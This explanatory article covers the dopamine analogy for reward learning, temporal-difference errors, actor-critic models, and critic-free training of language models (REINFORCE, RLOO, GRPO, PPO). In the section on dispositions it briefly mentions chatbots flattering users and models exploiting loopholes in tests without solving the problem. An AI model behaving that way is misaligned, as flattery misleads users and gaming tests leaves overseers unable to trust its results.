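# Critic-free training of language models and the dopamine analogy

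## What is the dopamine analogy?

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a few clusters of neurons in the midbrain send to many other parts of the brain, and animals rely on it to learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-scored behaviour more likely. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that bursts of dopamine activity closely resemble a quantity from reinforcement learning, roughly the reward a learner gets minus the reward it expected. The dopamine analogy reverses this comparison. It likens an AI system trained on reward to an animal with a dopamine system, and people use it to draw conclusions about the habits, or even the values, that the AI will pick up.

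According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013 partly echoed dopamine-based learning. The essay also presents a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, in which a mostly hardwired part of the brain supplies the signals that train the rest. The essay's author sees this theory as a lead for aligning future AI, but he grants that developers do not train language models in this brain-like way. Much of the reinforcement learning that they now apply to language models omits a learned estimate of future reward, which is central to the standard account of dopamine.

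### Prediction errors on the drive home

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who introduced the relevant algorithm in the 1980s, explain it in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* using the example of a commuter. She leaves the office at six on a Friday and expects to be home in 30 minutes. At 6:05 she reaches her car, sees that it is raining, and expects to need another 35 minutes. She makes good time on the highway, exits at 6:20, and expects another 15 minutes. At 6:30 she is stuck behind a slow truck and expects another 10. At 6:40 she turns into her own street and expects another 3, and she gets home at 6:43.

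Her *policy* is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability, such as taking the highway nine days out of ten. A *reward* is a number for how good an event was. Each minute on the road counts as −1 because she wants to be home early. An *outcome reward* would be a single score at the front door, here −43. The *value function* is the reward she can expect from a given situation onward if she keeps to her current policy: −30 at the office, −35 at the car, −15 at the highway exit. A *critic* is whatever learns these estimates, which is a separately trained network in an AI system and would be a brain circuit in an animal. A policy does not need a critic to run, since she could drive home on habit without forecasting her arrival.

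The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, compares each forecast with the one that follows it:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward on the step just taken, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the walk to the car gives −5 − 35 + 30 = −10, which means she now expects the trip to take ten minutes longer than she did at the office. The highway gives −15 − 15 + 35 = +5. The remaining legs give −5, −3 and 0. The five errors add up to −13, the gap between the 30 minutes she forecast at the office and the 43 she needed. A plain *reward-prediction error*, reward received minus reward expected, would have given her the whole −13 when she arrived, whereas the TD errors register each change in her forecast as it happens.

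She could also wait until she got home and then check each forecast against what happened. Suppose the trip from the highway exit took 23 minutes and she had expected 15. If she corrects half of each error, she raises that estimate by four minutes. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Monte Carlo method. The TD method instead moves each estimate toward the next one. This is called *bootstrapping*, which means updating an estimate or a policy from a later value estimate before the final outcome is known. Sutton and Barto imagine her on another day, stuck in a traffic jam 25 minutes after leaving the office and expecting to need 25 more. She already has good reason to think her original estimate of 30 minutes was too low, and bootstrapping lets her correct it immediately.

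Bootstrapping also helps with *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. If the forecasts are sensible, the leg-by-leg errors separate the good decision to take the highway from the bad luck of the truck, which a single score of −43 cannot do. A poor critic will lead to blame for the wrong actions.

### What the recordings showed

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, related this equation to recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice.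 When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment when the juice would have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so the brain must have kept track of when to expect the reward.

The TD error does the same thing. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so V stays at 0 until it does.

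| Moment | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Juice arrives, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

Schultz and his co-authors also simulated the learning. In their model, a cue sets off a chain of internal signals, one for each time step, and each signal has an adjustable weight. The value estimate is the weighted sum of the signals, and each weight changes in proportion to its signal times δ. They gave the model cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. At first, the only error came at step 60. Over repeated trials, it shifted to step 10, the time of the earliest cue that predicted the reward. When they left out the reward on one trial, the model produced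 a large negative error. They used the chain of signals for convenience and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over such a stretch of time.

The fit was impressive partly because the algorithm had not been designed to match dopamine neurons. But it was only a fit between two curves, and a neuron can track a quantity without driving any learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments that test whether dopamine neurons do drive learning, using an effect called blocking. If an animal already knows that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the same food, the animal learns next to nothing about the tone, because the food is expected and there is no error to learn from. When experimenters switched on rats' dopamine neurons at the moment the expected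 food arrived, the rats did learn about the added cue. In a companion experiment, experimenters briefly silenced the same kind of neuron while rats received exactly the food they expected, and the rats' response to the cues weakened, as if the food had been disappointing.

These experiments are good evidence that dopamine activity drives learning in both directions. They are weaker evidence for the particular formula, because any learning rule based on outcome minus expectation would predict the same results. Neuroscientists still dispute how much of dopamine's behaviour the TD error explains.

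### Actor and critic in the basal ganglia

Predicting juice and acting to get it are separate tasks. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, described how one error signal could train both. In his design, an actor holds the policy and picks actions. A critic estimates value and computes the error signal, δ, which corrects the critic's last forecast and strengthens or weakens the action the actor just took.

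Barto worked through the case that matters most for language models, in which reward comes only at the end. A monkey has to reach, grasp a morsel and bring it to its mouth, and only the taste counts as reward. All value estimates start at zero. The first time the monkey gets the sequence right by chance, δ is zero until the last step, where it is 1, so only the last action is strengthened. The critic then assigns some value to the situation just before the taste. The next time the monkey reaches that situation, δ is positive on arrival, which strengthens the second-to-last action. With repeated successes, the signal moves back to the start of the sequence and shrinks at the end as the food becomes predictable.

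δ has two components. One is r, the *primary reinforcement*, which affects an animal in ways that evolution has wired in. The other is γV(next) − V(now), which Barto identified with *secondary reinforcement*, where something that predicts reward comes to reinforce behaviour itself. He admitted that correcting one guess with another looks like the blind leading the blind. But he answered that the later guess includes one more piece of real data, so it is more like "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", and that under fairly general conditions the estimates converge on the right values.

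The proposed location of this machinery is the basal ganglia, a group of structures at the base of the forebrain that help to select actions. Their main input station, the striatum, receives signals from most of the cortex and a dense supply of dopamine. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, cite evidence that links its upper (dorsal) part to choosing actions and its lower (ventral) part to predicting value. That suggests that the dorsal part is the actor and the ventral part is the critic, with dopamine neurons carrying δ to both. How the connections from cortex to striatum change depends on activity in the sending cell, activity in the receiving cell, and the dopamine that follows, which is roughly the information an actor needs to credit the action it took.

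The anatomy is less settled than the diagram suggests. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, favours a version in which striosomes, small patches scattered through the striatum, serve as the critic and the surrounding tissue serves as the actor. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, a 2017 brain-imaging paper, treats the actor-critic design as one of several candidates for the algorithm the brain uses.

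### How developers train a language model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. As Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model receives a prompt and writes a complete response, a scoring system gives the response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the terms of the drive home, the model is the policy, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each token is an action. The score usually comes only at the end, like the taste of food in Barto's example. Some developers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally trains a critic, often a second large network, to estimate value at every token. Others use *critic-free* methods such as REINFORCE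 and GRPO, which compute their updates without a learned value function.

The scoring system that supplies the reward r may be a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or a reward model, a network trained to imitate human preferences. A reward model is easy to mistake for a critic because it is learned and judges responses, but it scores the finished response, whereas a critic predicts that score from a partial one. Barto's animal has both a fixed component that assigns primary reinforcement to sensory input and an adaptive component that learns to predict that reinforcement. Training with a reward model and no value network includes a counterpart to the fixed component but not to the adaptive one.

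### Six claims in one analogy

People who compare AI training to dopamine are usually making more than one claim. The comparison covers at least six, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

1. *Learning follows outcome minus expectation.* A reward changes behaviour to the extent that it beats or falls short of some reference level. In AI training the reference level is called a *baseline*, and the amount by which an action or response did better than the baseline is its *advantage*. Blocking is the classic evidence in animals.

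2. *The expectation comes from a learned predictor.* A trainer could subtract a fixed number, or the average of some recent scores, and still be learning from outcome minus expectation. The dopamine account asks for more than that: a critic whose forecasts improve with experience and differ from one situation to another.

3. *Errors arise moment by moment, through bootstrapping.* A learner can have a critic and still wait for the outcome. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, a 2016 modelling paper, sets out about the simplest actor-critic there is. After each reward the critic moves V by a fraction of r − V, and the actor changes its tendency to repeat the action by a fraction of the same difference. No later estimate enters into it. The travelling burst in the monkeys needs the full TD error, in which V(next) stands in for rewards that have not come yet.

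4. *Predictors of reward become reinforcing.* Once the light predicts juice, reaching the light can strengthen whatever the monkey did to get there, even if no juice follows on that occasion. In Barto's scheme this falls out of the bootstrapped term γV(next) − V(now). It is the step that would turn a learner trained on one kind of reward into a learner with many intermediate things that shape its behaviour, so a good deal hangs on it when people reason about the values of AI systems.

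5. *Learned values are consulted when choosing.* Schultz, Dayan and Montague built a simulated creature that looked around an arena of coloured blocks, blue ones holding the most reward and red ones the least. With only three learned weights, one for each colour, it could compare the value of looking here with the value of looking there, and a rise in value could steer it that way. Barto's actor is different. It selects actions from its own weights, and the critic matters only for changing those weights. Take the critic away once learning is over and the actor will carry on as before. So a system can owe its behaviour to a critic without using one to decide anything.

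6. *One scalar signal is broadcast to many connections.* A scalar is a single number, with no detail about what was good or why. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex, and in the earlier recordings the neurons fired in much the same way for apple as for juice. The 1997 article was frank about the cost. A learner that cannot tell which stimulus caused the change in the signal may learn the wrong thing, such as approaching food when it is thirsty.

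Some of these depend on others. Secondary reinforcement in Barto's sense needs bootstrapping, which needs a learned predictor. Learning from outcome minus expectation needs neither bootstrapping nor a learned predictor, and a broadcast number could be either a raw reward or an error.

### Dispositions, learning rules and wants

People usually care about this because they want to explain behaviour, such as why chatbots flatter people or why some models exploit loopholes in a test instead of solving the problem. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A chatbot that gives way to mistaken users on medicine, history and arithmetic has a disposition to give way, whether or not it has feelings or desires.

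A claim about a learning rule concerns how weights or synapses change after a reward, and doesn't require a view about what the learner feels or wants. One can check it by reading the training code or, in a brain, by recording from neurons and interfering with them. Barto wrote that the feedback he called reinforcement "need not involve pleasure or pain". Schultz, Dayan and Montague discuss a simple rule that amounts to repeating an action while δ is positive and trying a random new one otherwise. This rule accounts for how bees forage among flowers with variable yields, and is modeled on how bacteria climb toward nutrients.

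Saying that a system *wants* reward is a stronger claim. It means that the system represents reward, or some stand-in for it, and selects actions because they lead to it. The learning rule alone does not show whether this is true. Barto's actor responds only to the immediate signal δ, yet after enough training it acts as if it were planning several moves ahead for food. An observer would call it short-sighted if they inferred its aims from the rule, but might credit it with foresight it does not have if they went by its behaviour.

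Animals and language models also differ in when they learn. An animal's dopamine system works throughout its life, so learning and acting overlap. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A chatbot receives no reward or update when someone talks to it, so any dispositions it shows must already be in the weights from pretraining and later stages of training. The learning rule is one influence on those dispositions, along with the pretraining text, the prompts its developers chose and the behaviour they decided to score.

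## How does a language model learn from reward without a critic?

Critic-free training rests on a rule that predates ChatGPT by three decades. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered a neural network whose units behave partly at random. The network receives an input and produces an output, its environment sends back a single number r, and every weight w in the network changes by

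Δw = α(r − b)e

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, b is the baseline, and e measures how fast the log-probability of the output would rise if w rose slightly. The update therefore makes an output more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Williams called this family of rules REINFORCE, an acronym built from the terms of the formula, although Lambert suspects the word came first.

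In a language model, the output is a response, the randomness comes from sampling tokens, and r is the outcome reward. The rule works without a forecast of that reward, but a trainer can add one through b. Much of the difference between current methods is in what they use for b.

### From expected reward to an update

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let R(y) be the score that y would get. The model's average score on the prompt is

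J = Σ π(y)R(y)

where the sum runs over every response the model could write. Training should move the weights in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇J, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight. The scores themselves don't depend on the weights, since an answer is right or wrong no matter which model wrote it, so only the probabilities have slopes:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y)R(y)

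This is correct, but nobody can compute it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses that are just ten tokens long. A trainer can only sample some responses and take an average, and for that each term has to be a probability multiplied by something. Calculus provides the missing step. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity, so ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), and therefore ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y). Substituting this into the sum gives

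∇J = Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y) = E[R(y)∇log π(y)]

where E stands for the average over responses that the model itself writes. So the trainer samples a response, scores it, multiplies the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and steps in that direction. A single sample gives a noisy estimate of ∇J, but the estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many samples is exactly right. The scoring system can be anything that returns a number, because no step of the calculation requires its slope.

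Suppose a toy model can give only two answers, a right one with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0, and a single weight sets the probability p of the right answer through an S-shaped logistic curve. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the weight is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. If p is 0.25, the right answer produces an update of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 a quarter of the time, and the wrong answer produces no update. The average update is 0.1875, which is the true slope of p at that point.

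### Why a baseline does no harm

Adding 10 to both rewards in the toy case changes the update to 11 × 0.75 = 8.25 for the right answer and 10 × −0.25 = −2.5 for the wrong one. The average is still 0.1875, but three updates in four now push the weight in the wrong direction, so training relies on the rarer, larger corrections. This is undesirable, according to course notes from the National University of Singapore, because a constant added to every reward carries no information about which response was better but can drastically change the update computed from a given set of samples.

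Subtracting a baseline removes the constant. It is safe as long as the baseline b doesn't depend on which response the model happened to sample. The average effect of b on the update is

E[b∇log π(y)] = bΣ π(y)∇log π(y) = bΣ ∇π(y) = b∇Σ π(y) = b∇1 = 0

Independence allows b to come out of the sum. The next step runs the log-derivative step backwards. After that, the sum of the slopes becomes the slope of the sum, and since probabilities always add up to 1, that slope is zero. Replacing R with R − b therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

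E[(R(y) − b)∇log π(y)] = ∇J

Intuitively, if every response earned the same reward, there would be no reason to favour any of them, so the updates they produce must cancel on average.

Williams proved the result for baselines that change over time or depend on the input. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, goes through the same proof token by token, allowing the baseline b to depend on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, but not on the next token. A critic's estimate satisfies that condition, so PPO can use one as a baseline without biasing the update.

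The baseline affects the *variance*, the spread of individual updates around their average. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives an update of 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 for the right answer and −0.25 × −0.25 ≈ 0.06 for the wrong one. Both updates push toward the right answer. The average update is still 0.1875, but the variance drops from about 0.105 to 0.047.

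A baseline doesn't always help. If the model in the toy case is already right 90% of the time, subtracting 0.9 makes the updates much noisier than subtracting nothing, because the occasional wrong answer causes a very large update. Williams acknowledged that his analysis gave no basis for ranking baselines, although researchers generally believed that comparing rewards with past experience improved learning. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) states that scoring each action by its true advantage, with the value function as the baseline, comes close to the lowest possible variance. The value function is unknown in practice, so a trainer has to estimate it.

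### Other responses as the baseline

The estimate that takes the least computation is a running average of past rewards, but it ignores the prompt. If a model solves half of its training problems, 0.5 is a poor forecast for both the easiest and the hardest of them. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, sampled several outputs for the same input and used their rewards as baselines for one another. They applied this method to the travelling salesman problem, in which a program looks for a short route through a set of cities. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to language models that learn from human preferences. The method requires extra sampling but does not require training a second network.

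Let G be the number of responses to a prompt and Rᵢ the score of response i. Three widely used methods define the advantage Aᵢ as follows.

- **RLOO**, or REINFORCE leave-one-out: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other G − 1 responses)
- **GRPO**: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/std, where the mean and the standard deviation cover all G rewards
- **Dr. GRPO**, short for "GRPO done right": Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about a mathematics model. A year later, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO.

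Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times, and a program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Two answers are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. Dr. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward, so a correct answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. RLOO subtracts the mean of the other seven rewards, so a correct answer gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. GRPO divides the Dr. GRPO values by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433, so a correct answer gets about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58.

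| Correct answers | Response | Dr. GRPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | correct | +0.75 | +0.86 | +1.73 |
| 2 of 8 | wrong | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | correct | +0.125 | +0.14 | +0.38 |
| 7 of 8 | wrong | −0.875 | −1.00 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When seven of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is close to that of a correct answer, so each correct answer gets only a small push and the wrong one gets a large push. When all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and there is no learning signal. GRPO would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation. Eight wrong answers also give no signal, so a problem that is far too hard for the model contributes as little to training as one it has mastered.

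These silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick's *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them. Larger groups also help. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, but it will fail all 64 attempts in a group of the size used in *DeepSeekMath* only about 4% of the time.

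Partial credit can separate responses that are all wrong, but in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it did not reliably make models better at writing fully correct programs. The researchers scored programs by the share of tests they passed instead of requiring them to pass every test. With this scoring, 77.5% of the groups that had any signal contained at least three different scores. However, passing most of the tests was a poor guide to how close a program was to being right, and programs that each passed some of the tests often pushed the weights in conflicting directions.

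### Which advantages are unbiased

RLOO is unbiased. The model samples the other responses independently, so their average doesn't depend on the response being evaluated, and the baseline proof applies.

Dr. GRPO does not quite meet the condition, because each response's own reward makes up 1/G of the mean. Fortunately the effect is simple:

Rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (RLOO advantage of response i)

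The expected update is therefore (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives. With eight responses, it points in the same direction as the true gradient and is seven-eighths as long, which a slightly higher learning rate can correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls Dr. GRPO unbiased on these grounds, which is fair up to that constant factor.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a bigger change, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick show that when rewards are 0 or 1, a group's update is the average gradient of its correct responses minus the average gradient of its wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards in GRPO and by the square of that standard deviation in Dr. GRPO. For a group with four correct and four wrong responses, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25. For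 a seven-to-one split, they are about 0.33 and 0.11. GRPO therefore gives the evenly split group about 1.5 times the weight of the other, while Dr. GRPO gives it about 2.3 times.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the bias more strongly, claiming that nearly decided prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the one response that differs from the rest, which gets −2.65 in the seven-to-one group, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in an even group. But the average size of the advantage across all eight responses is smaller in the seven-to-one group, at about 0.66 compared with 1 in the even group.

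With very large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate from 5% to 6% counts for more than twice as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. With groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1 by Bay and Yearick's formulas, because so many of the hard problem's groups give no learning signal.

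*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards as a source of difficulty bias that should be removed. Lambert is less sure, because dropping the division gives less weight to groups with one success among many failures, and a model may have the most to learn from those groups. Both choices are mathematically valid. With the division, GRPO optimizes a different objective from average reward, which someone who cares more about hard problems might prefer.

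The original GRPO formula also departs from the true gradient by dividing each response's total update by its length in tokens. Suppose two of the six wrong answers in the first example are 100 and 1,000 tokens long. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Dr. GRPO drops this division too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations it checked, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Some trainers instead divide by the total length of all the responses in the group, which gives every token in the group the same weight, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

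### Clipping

Writing responses is slow, so trainers often take more than one step on the same batch. Lambert puts the usual number between one and four. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO deals with this by tracking a ratio for each token,

ρ = (token's probability now)/(token's probability when sampled)

and maximizing

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

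where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. GRPO keeps this part of PPO and changes only where the advantage A comes from.

Say ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the token contributes nothing more to the update. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens might have pushed a token with a positive advantage down to 0.07. The unclipped term is then smaller, so the token still contributes to the update, pushing its probability back up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes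 the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one.

Because the limits are proportional, unlikely tokens reach them after small absolute changes. A token whose probability starts at 0.001 stops contributing at 0.0012. Lambert warns that this can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as the start of a key reasoning step.

On the first step of each batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient of ρA is then A∇log π, so the update is REINFORCE with whatever advantage the trainer has chosen. *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch, so clipping should have had no effect in the original GRPO run. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of PPO's loss on average in their experiments, and that turning it off made no meaningful difference. When clipping does take effect, it throws away part of the gradient, so even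 RLOO's advantages would no longer give an exactly unbiased update.

*DeepSeekMath* also trained the model to maximize reward minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now leave out this penalty.

### One advantage for every token

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

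log π(y) = log π(y₁) + log π(y₂) + … + log π(yₙ)

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of this sum by one number, so every token gets the same advantage. In the group with two correct answers, GRPO assigns +1.73 to every token of a correct response, including the step that solved the problem, a false start that the model later abandoned, and the final full stop. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that since nothing scores the intermediate tokens, trainers may as well treat the entire response as one action.

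Tokens with the same advantage can receive updates of very different sizes. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 minus its probability. With equal advantages, the effect on the raw score is therefore 90 times as strong for a token that had a 10% chance as for one that had a 99% chance. Most tokens in a fluent response are close to certain, so the update mainly affects the points where the model could easily have written something else.

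A critic-free method identifies which of those points mattered by comparing responses. Suppose all eight responses start with the word "Let". The two correct responses push that word up by 1.73 each and the six incorrect ones push it down by 0.58 each, so the pushes cancel. If only four responses start with "Let", including both correct ones, the word gets a net push of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.31, even if the first word has no effect on the answer. Over many groups, coincidences like this should average out, while an opening that improves the odds of a correct answer will keep gaining probability.

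This method has to average over many samples to work out which actions deserve credit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the variance of this kind of estimate. The limit grows in proportion to the number of actions, which for a language model is the number of tokens.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit when the response gets a single score at the end, but it doesn't require a single score. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step with a separate reward model. A token's advantage was then the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that ended at or after it, so early and late tokens could get different credit without a critic.

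### What changes with a critic

PPO normally gives each token its own advantage by asking how the critic's estimate changed along the way. The standard recipe is *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman and colleagues developed while training simulated robots to run. It adds up the TD errors, δ, from token t onward:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The new parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count toward the current token's credit. Language-model trainers usually set γ to 1, and the value after the last token is 0. They train the critic alongside the policy, typically by minimizing the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

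At λ = 0, the advantage is only the first term, the one-step TD error. At λ = 1, all the errors count in full, and the intermediate estimates cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the only reward is a final score R, the advantage is then R − V(sₜ), the outcome minus a baseline, which is the critic's estimate just before token t.

A correct response with four steps, each treated as a single action, illustrates the difference. The critic's estimates before the steps are 0.25, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90. The second step contains a mistake, which the third step corrects.

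| Step | V before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Makes a slip | 0.50 | −0.30 | +0.08 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Repairs the slip | 0.20 | +0.70 | +0.75 | +0.80 | +0.75 |
| States the answer | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.75 |

The last column assumes that the response came from the group with two correct answers. Only λ = 0 penalizes the slip. At λ = 1 the slip gets a positive advantage because the response turned out well, but the advantages still differ between steps because the baseline changes. Setting λ to 1 removes bootstrapping but keeps the critic. Dr. GRPO gives the same result as λ = 1 with a critic whose estimate stayed at 0.25 throughout. This is like the commuter judging every leg of her trip against the forecast she made at the office.

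Assigning credit more finely can bias the update. At λ = 1, with γ also at 1 and before any clipping, the expected update is correct however poor the critic is, because V(sₜ) depends only on text before the token. At λ = 0, the expected update is correct only if the critic's estimates are. If the critic had put the value after the slip at 0.80 instead of 0.20, the slip would get +0.30 and the repair only +0.10. Values of λ between 0 and 1 reduce this bias but don't remove it.

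Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than variance, because extra samples average out variance, while biased updates can make training converge on a poor policy even with unlimited data. The critic's errors may shrink as it learns, but the policy learns from them in the meantime.

Choosing λ is harder for long responses. At λ = 0.95, the estimate that uses the actual outcome gets only 0.6% of the weight for a token a hundred places before the end, and the rest goes to estimates that rely on the critic's later forecasts. Wei and colleagues raise λ as responses get longer. In one of their settings, the estimate that uses the actual outcome keeps about 14% of the weight even at the first token of a long response.

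## Why was the critic dropped, and is it coming back?

The first chatbots that learned from human feedback had critics. OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes a trained critic as a standard component of such systems at the time. The critic was typically a copy of the language model with a different final layer, which output a single estimated value instead of a probability for each possible next token. Open projects largely abandoned critics after January 2025. Since then, several research groups have repaired them and reported better results than with GRPO, at least under some conditions.

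### The case for dropping it

Researchers had mostly tested PPO on video games and simulated robots, where rewards accumulate over a long run and two attempts can turn out very differently. A critic reduces that variance. In early 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that language models need this less, because training starts from a strong pretrained model rather than random behaviour. At most points in a response, the pretrained model already gives nearly all the probability to a handful of sensible tokens. In their experiments with human preferences, simple REINFORCE methods did better than PPO.

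GRPO appeared in *DeepSeekMath* the same month, and the reasons for it were more practical. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), dropping the value function saves a lot of memory, and the value function is hard to train anyway when only the last token of a response gets a reward. PPO typically needs four large networks in memory: the model in training, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy. That is the count in de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*

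In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model trained with GRPO that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares GRPO and PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the usual default, but nearly matched it with λ at 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because a critic is usually about as big as the model being trained and adds a lot of memory and computation. That is a fair reason to drop the critic, but it doesn't show that a model learns less with one.

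The comparison was also narrow, because DeepSeek tried only two values of λ and the best ones may lie between them. For responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues set λ to 0.999888, which a search in steps of 0.01 would miss. At this value, the actual outcome keeps about 40% of the weight at the first token of the longest responses. Their models earned clearly higher rewards with this setting than with λ at 1.

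These objections aren't equally strong. A developer may accept the extra memory use, and the unreliable estimates might be fixable. The single reward at the end makes values hard to learn, but it also leaves more credit assignment for a critic to do.

### How value estimates go wrong

*VinePPO* (2024) tested the accuracy of PPO's critic by stopping solutions partway, having the model finish each one many times, and treating the average score as the true value at that point. The critic barely beat chance at picking the better of alternative next steps. The paper also tested replacing the critic with a handful of fresh continuations from each intermediate step. These gave better value estimates than the critic on both maths datasets, and the models trained this way solved more problems.

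The same critic had an *explained variance* close to 1. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than a constant. The two findings are compatible because a critic can have a high explained variance by learning which problems are hard, while credit assignment requires identifying which step within a solution changed the odds of success.

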